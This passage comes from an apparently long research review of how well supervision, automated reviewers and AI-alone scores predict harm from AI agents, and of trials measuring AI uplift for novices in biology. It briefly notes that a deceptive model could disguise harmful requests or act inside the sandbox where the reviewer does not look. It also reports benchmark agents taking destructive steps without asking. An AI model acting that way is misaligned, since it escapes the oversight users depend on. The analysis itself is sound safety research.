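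Other users keep the approval prompts but write standing rules that exempt certain commands. A narrow rule might let the agent run a program that formats code, while a broad one might let it run any Python program. Because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, the broad rule lets the agent do almost anything without approval.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one for Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of active users with a broad rule could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter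 to about half. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its checks turned off.

These gaps reduce the value of a good reviewer most. Take the earlier example of 200 harmful attempts in 10,000 tasks, and suppose that harmful attempts are equally common in every session. If a quarter of sessions skip permission checks, only 150 attempts can reach a reviewer. If standing rules exempt half of those, 75 remain:

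| Harmful attempts that reach a reviewer | Get through if the reviewer catches 60% | Get through if the reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 80 | 173 |
| 150 | 110 | 180 |
| 75 | 155 | 190 |

With a 60% catch rate, an autonomous test would overstate the harm by a factor of 2.5 if every attempt reached the reviewer, but by only about 1.3 if 75 did. With a 13.6% catch rate, attempts that don't reach the reviewer make little difference, because the reviewer stops so few of the ones that do.

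Harmful attempts may be more common or more damaging in some sessions than in others. Some people skip checks only in an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage, which would make the gaps in supervision less serious. Others skip them during long, ambitious tasks, which give the agent more chances to go wrong.

### From human prompts to automated checks

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that asking users about every file change and shell command was safe but meant they could not "kick off a large task and walk away". It recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

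On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. People who had already set a different default kept it. Large organisations and API users still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, on the same kinds of plan. It promised to email the administrators of large organisations before changing their default.

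Other companies have built similar reviewers but haven't made them universal. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. Amazon's reviewer for Kiro, added in November, approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

When auto-review replaces manual approval, few decisions reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of those and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and it stopped to ask a person three times.

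In Claude Code, the user gets manual prompts again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Because these prompts follow repeated signs of trouble, people may read them more carefully than the earlier, much more routine ones. But users may also have been away from the work for hours and have to catch up on what the agent was doing. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, it ends the session because there is nobody to ask.

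*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three business customers, reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at one customer, the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. He could review the changes then, but he had not supervised the agent overnight.

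The engineers whom Vorwerck interviewed keep some decisions for themselves. One at the software company Gusto checks every action an agent takes on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they are sent. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their examples don't show how common such caution is. They do suggest that companies can shift to automated checks and still keep people involved in the riskiest decisions.

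Review of the finished work is also becoming partly automatic. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lets a company set how many people must approve a change to each part of its code and where Claude may approve it instead.

### What current agents ask people to approve

Outside Claude Code, the default reviewer is often still a person:

| Product | What needs approval | Default reviewer |
|---|---|---|
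| Claude Code on individual and team plans | Shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project, unless a narrow rule allows them | AI classifier |
| Codex | Actions outside the sandbox, including network access | User |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Actions that can change data | A person |
| Dots, when making a purchase | Every purchase | User |
| Mistral's Work agent | Creating, changing, sending, posting or deleting anything in an external system | User |

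Codex asks for approval less often than Claude Code did under its old default because Codex's sandbox limits the damage it can do. Codex can usually edit files in the current project without asking, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that network access is off by default. Users can have Auto-review decide on approval requests or tell Codex never to ask. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so the same actions still need approval.

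Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, work in the background and look for ways to help before the user asks. Before an agent buys something, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). This is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "OK", and purchases are much rarer than shell commands. But OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases over time, so even this approval step may not last.

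For other work, a dot may do a lot before it needs approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television has become cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that, since 2 December 2026, users have also been able to view background work and stop or redirect a task. This view allows supervision only if users open it.

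Companies using OpenAI's workspace agents can also loosen the default. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes human approval for actions that can change data, with "flexibility for authors to configure approval behavior". An employee who relies on an agent may therefore get whatever level of supervision its author chose. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* promises that nothing important happens in a connected tool without the user's approval, which is closer to what people usually mean by supervision when they contrast supervised agents with autonomous tests.

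### Forecasting how long supervision will last

A forecast of harm from a supervised agent needs one more term, v, for the share of harmful attempts that reach a reviewer:

expected harm = N × r × (1 − vc) × s

The share of attempts that reviewers see, v, and the share of those they catch, c, can both change while the model stays the same. Suppose c is 60%, and v falls from 90% to 50% over a year as users turn off prompts. The share of attempts that get through rises from 46% to 70%, so harm rises by about half, though the agent would get the same result in an autonomous test. If c is only 13.6%, the same fall in v raises harm by about 6%.

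In August 2026, the default changed from human approval to Anthropic's classifier. If the classifier catches as many harmful actions in real work as it did in the experiment, the change made people safer if they had been approving prompts without reading them. Someone who used to read every command carefully may have become less safe. A July forecast that assumed human approval would have been out of date for both groups within weeks.

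Automated checks are easier to include in a forecast than people are. Testers can run the agent and the classifier together thousands of times without recruiting anyone, and this resembles the product more closely than testing the agent alone. The results still depend on which actions the classifier checks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

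Nearly all the usage data come from coding, and most come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied. Its session figures also leave out non-interactive use, which may get less supervision and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Supervision may last longer in other fields. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it, so Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly there. Until companies publish usage data from those fields, forecasters can estimate the harm under full supervision, current supervision and no supervision, and revise the forecast whenever a default setting changes.

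## Whether an AI's score alone predicts the score of a person using it

An AI-alone score is an AI system's score on a task without human involvement, and a joint score is the score a person and the system get on the same task together. If AI-alone scores reliably predicted joint scores, evaluators could test a model by itself to work out how much it would help someone planning an attack. Trials on dangerous tasks are rare, but researchers have compared the two scores on maths questions, medical scenarios, image classification and programming.

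### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models. The questions covered conceptual physics, moral judgement and three levels of maths. Each of 650 online workers answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one. They earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The "answer-first" group had to try each question themselves before consulting the chatbot, while the "direct-to-AI" group could consult it straight away.

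Workers chose what to type, but the interface stopped them from copying and pasting the question because the researchers wanted to imitate people who have a question in mind rather than written down.

They also gave both models the questions directly, 50 times each, in two formats. In the letter-only format, which many public leaderboards use, the model could reply only with A, B, C or D. In the free-text format, it could answer however it liked, and GPT-4o then picked out the final answer. The table shows the accuracy of people alone, the models alone and people in the direct-to-AI group:

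| Model and subject | Person alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | Person using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% |
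| Llama, high school maths | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

Letter-only scores differed from the joint scores by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. The two formats could also be off in opposite directions. In high school maths, GPT-4o's letter-only score was 21 points below the joint score, while its free-text score was 15 points above it. An evaluator with only one of these scores would not know whether to adjust it up or down.

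The AI-alone scores correctly predicted which model would score higher when people used it, but they overestimated the gap. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in the free-text test, but by only 9 points in the direct-to-AI group and 5 in the answer-first group, where people used the models.

The ban on pasting probably lowered the joint scores. Someone who pastes the whole question and copies the answer should score about as well as the model in the free-text test, so a determined user could avoid much of the loss. This works only when the user can put the whole task into words and recognise the answer in the reply.

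### What the correlations allow a forecaster to say

Chang and colleagues also checked whether the questions that were easy for the AI alone were easy for people using it. The correlation between free-text accuracy and joint accuracy was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI group and 0.46 in the answer-first group, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Only a few people answered each question, so the joint scores are noisy, which lowers the correlation. Even with that noise, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people had matched the AI's accuracy.

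Predictions of joint accuracy improved somewhat when the researchers used user-alone scores as well as AI-alone scores. The correlation rose to 0.55 for the answer-first group and 0.63 for the direct-to-AI group.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, which is 30% for a correlation of 0.55 and 40% for 0.63. The typical error shrinks by a smaller percentage. If joint accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, a forecaster who guessed the average every time would typically be off by 25 points. With a correlation of 0.63, the typical error would be about 19 points, and with 0.55 it would be about 21.

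Such a prediction is more useful for rough comparisons. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.63 will correctly pick the easier of two random questions about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That could help a tester choose which tasks to study with real people, but it would be a weak basis for deciding that a particular task is safe.

A correlation also can't show how large the gap between the two scores is. If people using the AI scored 20 points below the AI alone on every question, the correlation would be perfect, but the AI-alone score would overestimate the joint score by 20 points every time. Because these correlations compare questions, they also don't show whether a better model produces better joint scores. With only two models, the study provides little evidence on that.

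### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger gap. They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them to choose one of five actions, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

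The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted.

When given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and were worse at naming relevant conditions.

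The scoring may explain some of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring for choosing an action didn't have this problem, and the gap there was much smaller, about 12 points.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. People also lost correct answers after the model replied. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people finally named, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

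Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions covering the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening symptom might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. The data are from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Still, random assignment makes the study strong evidence that people can fail to benefit from a model that does well alone.

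### When the combination beats the better of the two

A single study's result may depend on its task or design. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

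On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). The AI's score alone therefore tended to underestimate the joint score when the AI was the weaker partner and overestimate it when the AI was the stronger one.

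Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In two cases where the AI alone scored 73%, people using the AI scored 69% and 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't.

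The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost performance when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as they do in an approval step. Combinations did better when people created something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

The analysis covered only tasks with separate scores for the person and the AI. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out tasks that one or both can't do alone but can do together. This gap matters for misuse because the excluded tasks could include attacks that need physical work.

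Later work has mostly supported the average result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the original analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022–23, which suggested the losses might be disappearing. But the much larger *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, again found that people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The first result rests on 1,955 comparisons and the second on only 171, because few studies of people using AI also report how the AI does alone.

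Experiments may also give people too little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only ten of the 74 papers behind the original analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the studies experimentally varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

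If feedback helps, joint scores from short experiments will understate what practised users can do. An attacker gets this feedback immediately, because the program either works or fails, but a person who approves an agent's commands usually doesn't find out which approvals were mistakes.

### Agents with and without a user

Chatbot studies leave out much of what agents do, such as running commands and changing files over many steps. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how agents perform on such tasks with and without a user, though both use another AI model to play the user.

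*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, each with three agent programs, making 33 configurations. Each configuration attempted the same 101 command-line tasks in two modes. In the autonomous mode, the agent received complete instructions at the start. In the collaborative mode, a simulated user revealed the instructions gradually, changed some requirements and decided whether to authorise risky steps. The same automatic check graded the result in both modes.

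For the 11 configurations that used Claude Code, the average success rate was 47.4% alone and 46.8% with the user. But many individual results changed when the user was involved. In 17.9% of runs a failure became a success, and in 18.5% a success became a failure, though some of these changes were due to chance.

The autonomous scores were fairly good at predicting how the agents would rank when working with a user. Across all 33 configurations, the published success rates alone and with a user correlate at about 0.79. Without the two weakest models, the correlation falls to about 0.55, so autonomous scores separated weak agents from strong ones better than they ranked the strong ones. In OpenAI's Codex, Qwen3.8 Max scored 15.7 points higher with the user involved than alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 points lower.

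Liu and colleagues also graded how well the agents worked with the user, including whether they followed earlier instructions, disclosed risks and asked before doing something destructive. The agent failed at least one of these checks in 91% of the successful collaborative runs. Agents passed 98.8% of the scenarios where the user changed a requirement several times, but only 54.4% of those that tested whether they still respected earlier constraints.

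The overall collaboration score can make agents look worse than they are. An agent gets credit for a type of situation only if it passes every check in at least 75% of the tasks where that situation arises. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% for safety with two of the three agent programs because it never reached this standard, but it could still have behaved safely in some tasks. Even so, a success rate that ignores safety failures is a poor guide to harm, because an agent can finish the task while doing something the user never authorised.

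In *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from human participation. They tested five older models on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. Working with a simulated user as an equal partner raised the agent's success rate by 8.4 points on average, compared with working alone. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, but Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't make use of the help.

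The two benchmarks probably disagree because they gave the agent different information in the autonomous mode. Liu and colleagues supplied the complete instructions, so the user had little to add. In many of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the user knew something the agent needed, such as which flight to book. An agent working alone had to guess, so its low score had little to do with its skill.

More involvement from the user brought further gains but also new failures. On coding and research tasks, Wu and colleagues had the simulated user volunteer information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent to ask. GPT-4.1 then solved 27 tasks that it had failed as an equal partner, but failed 13 that it had solved in that role. In those 13, the user had stepped in too early or added something redundant or distracting.

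An agent's skill may also affect when it involves a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, had four models guide either their own piece or a person's piece through a maze. The three models that solved nearly every maze alone almost always moved their own piece first, unless the person's piece was closer to the goal. In that case, they involved the person about 80% of the time. The weakest model showed no such pattern. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, so the result is better evidence about the models than about how ordinary people would respond.

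### What simulated users leave out

In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the simulated user has a script with every requirement and can reread it at any time. The simulated user has to pass on all the requirements before the conversation can end, and may not approve a choice that the script doesn't cover. A real user can forget a requirement, describe it wrongly or approve a plan without reading it.

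In 35 of the tasks used by Wu and colleagues, some actions required the user's permission. When the agent's only contact with the user was to request permission and receive a decision, it never took a protected action without approval, and it scored 100% for safety. That score doesn't measure whether a person would have refused a harmful request, and the experiments on approval suggest that people often wouldn't.

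Comparisons confirm that simulated users do better than real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for real people. They also varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming the right conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success.

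Chang and colleagues found that a simulator predicted joint accuracy better after training on real conversations from their study. The untrained simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do, and its correlation with real joint accuracy was about 0.4 for both GPT-4o and Llama, lower than the correlation for the AI's own free-text score. After training, the simulator's correlation on new questions was 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama.

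A simulator trained this way can only reproduce behaviour that its data contain. Chang and colleagues' participants answered 13 questions in about 25 minutes, so a simulator trained on their conversations can't learn how someone behaves after hundreds of requests. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded longer work, following 50 professionals as they worked with agents for 115 hours, but models don't yet predict such behaviour well. The professionals used 65.9% of the agents' outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%, and GPT-6 scored only 51.3 out of 100 at forecasting which of these they would do. Simulated users, which Kulveit and colleagues propose as a middle tier of testing, are therefore better suited to finding problems in how agents communicate than to estimating how many errors people will catch.

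### Why the scores differ

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing average performance with and without AI can't explain why a combination does well. The studies above point to five causes, which affect the joint score in different ways:

| What the person does | Effect on the joint score, compared with AI alone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks poorly | Lowers it | Chang and colleagues found that people often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number the model needed |
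| Withholds information | Lowers it | In Bean and colleagues' sample, more than half of the users began with an incomplete description |
| Rejects good output | Lowers it | Bean and colleagues' participants often left out correct conditions that the model had suggested |
| Accepts bad output | Leaves it unchanged | With AI help, Chang and colleagues' participants changed 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones |
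| Adds what the model lacks | Raises it | Wu and colleagues' agents did better when the user supplied missing facts or corrected a draft |

People who accept an AI's bad output can do worse than they would have done alone. They miss a chance to do better than the AI, but they don't do worse than it, because it would have made the same mistake without them. The exception is when a bad question led to the bad output, since the AI might have been right if the person had asked properly.

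In Chang and colleagues' study, people using GPT-4o seemed to make more errors by asking poor questions than by rejecting correct answers. When they got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, the model had given them the correct answer in only 36% of conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. People also solved some questions that GPT-4o nearly always failed alone. In about half of these cases, the model had given them the right answer, which suggests that their way of asking had helped. In the others, they found the answer without it.

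A good instruction can also do damage if an agent handles it badly. Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated a request for a small change as a replacement for the whole task. Most of the losses came in tasks where a new request had to fit with earlier requirements.

A simple formula combines the losses and gains:

joint score = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g

Here a is the AI-alone score, l is the share of the AI's successes that the person loses, and g is the share of its failures that the person rescues. Suppose people lose 10% of the successes and rescue 30% of the failures. If the AI scores 50% alone, the joint score is 60%. If it scores 75%, the joint score is also 75%, and if it scores 95%, the joint score is 87%. A stronger AI leaves fewer failures to rescue and more successes to lose, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. This could also explain how a model can outscore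 the novices who use it, as has happened in biology.

In this example, each extra point on the AI-alone test adds only 0.6 points to the joint score, so the test overstates how much the joint score improves from one model to the next. But l and g depend on the user too. Someone who learns to describe the whole task and to recognise a good answer will lose fewer of the AI's successes. If a task includes a step that the AI can't do, a is zero and the joint score equals g, which an autonomous test doesn't measure.

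## Biology: test scores against trials with novices and experts

Much of biology is physical work that a language model can't do, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid or keeping cells alive. Tests of a model alone usually replace this work with questions about it, and by early 2025 models answered them very well. METR reports in its post about biology trials that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until then, companies could cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model wasn't dangerous. After that, they needed to know whether a novice could do more in a real laboratory with such a model than without one.

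### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

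The five tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

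Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, even though the AI had scored high on tests.

The AI group did better on some partial measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because access to AI could have affected who kept attending, although 64 people remained in each group.

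Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. In an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

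Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why so few completions leave the result uncertain

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. There were three, and the chances multiply, so someone with a 40% chance at each would complete all three only about 6% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded and two fewer in the internet group, AI would have seemed to double the success rate.

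The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an 80% chance, it would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. The table gives the results as ratios, where 1 means that AI made no difference and 2 means that it doubled the success rate:

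| What the ratio compares | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completion of the core tasks, estimated from all the data | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success at a typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last row is the best single summary of the trial. AI probably made people somewhat more successful at a typical task, with an estimated 85.5% probability of any benefit, but the interval includes both a modest decrease in success and more than a doubling. The researchers turned to this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so another trial needs to confirm the result. The evidence against a very large effect is stronger, because the trial would almost certainly have shown it if mid-2025 models had made novices five times as successful.

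### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work that needs no laboratory. The research team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others were design or programming tasks that could take up to 13 hours. Participants could use either the internet alone or a choice of leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

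Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The 4.16 multiplier describes an improvement on low scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment. Even with AI, novices got about five answers in six wrong. They could still beat experts because the questions were hard for everyone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that on one of the benchmarks, a test of practical virology, experts answered only 22.1% of questions in their own fields correctly.

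The models alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. This fits findings from other fields, where people using a model do worse than the model alone because they ask poor questions or reject good answers. The models' scores alone would have correctly predicted that AI would help a lot with these tasks, but would have overstated how well novices would do.

The size of the effect is less certain because a large share of the study's many answers came from a few people. Ten people with no scientific background answered all the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and usually did one long task each, randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

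Some features of the study probably made AI look less useful than it could be. Most of the people answering written questions received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to get the most out of the models. For one of the long tasks, the researchers gave every novice the paper containing the key method, which left less for AI to add. The models' safeguards didn't hinder participants much, however, since 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

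### Bad advice or untrained hands

Both trials used models from around mid-2025 and compared using them with using the internet. The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, just below the start of the interval for computer-based tasks at 2.63. The outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. But they reach the same general conclusion in their review of the field, that AI has helped people mostly with digital work and physical skill remains a substantial barrier.

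The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. A beginner may not recognise healthy cells under a microscope even after a model has described them. On this view, AI-alone scores overstate the danger because they measure a part of the work that was never the main obstacle.

A reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, used participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to work out where people in the AI group went wrong. They concentrated on deciding what materials to combine and how, a step that people could do entirely at a computer.

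Sixty people requested materials for this task, and 12 completed it. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded in the laboratory, so the success rate at the physical stage was 41%. The rate was 21% in the original analysis, which counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, even though many people had requested several materials, only some of which were right. That count made it seem that a lack of hands-on skill had stopped 44 people.

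The people who chose correctly may have been the more careful ones, so the true rate for novices in general could be lower. Even so, about half of those who started the task failed before their laboratory skills mattered, partly because models that had outscored experts on benchmarks gave them wrong advice on a digital problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

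What to expect from newer models depends on why people failed. Better advice would make little difference if nearly all the failures came from poor manual skill, but it could raise the number of successes considerably if bad advice caused half of them. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial provides mixed evidence for this. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard for novices, but about 94% of participants failed to complete the whole sequence.

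Automation could weaken the barrier further. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly. If machines took over more of the manual lab work, scores from tests of AI alone would better predict physical results, at least for people with access to such machines.

### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

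On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The paper gives a total of three for the control group but describes only one success on each attempt. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what participants could have done alone.

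The observations from the pilot are more useful than the numbers because they revealed two problems that a written benchmark would not detect. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve this, but users then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

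In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI has not published the number of participants or the success rate of a comparison group, so the size of the effect is unknown. The link with heavier use may also reflect motivation, since people who try harder may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in growing cells.

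AISI gives a firmer figure for written work. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 34% of the AI group had done so. The effect on digital work is again large, and close to the one Zhang and colleagues found.

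### Trials with experts and newer models

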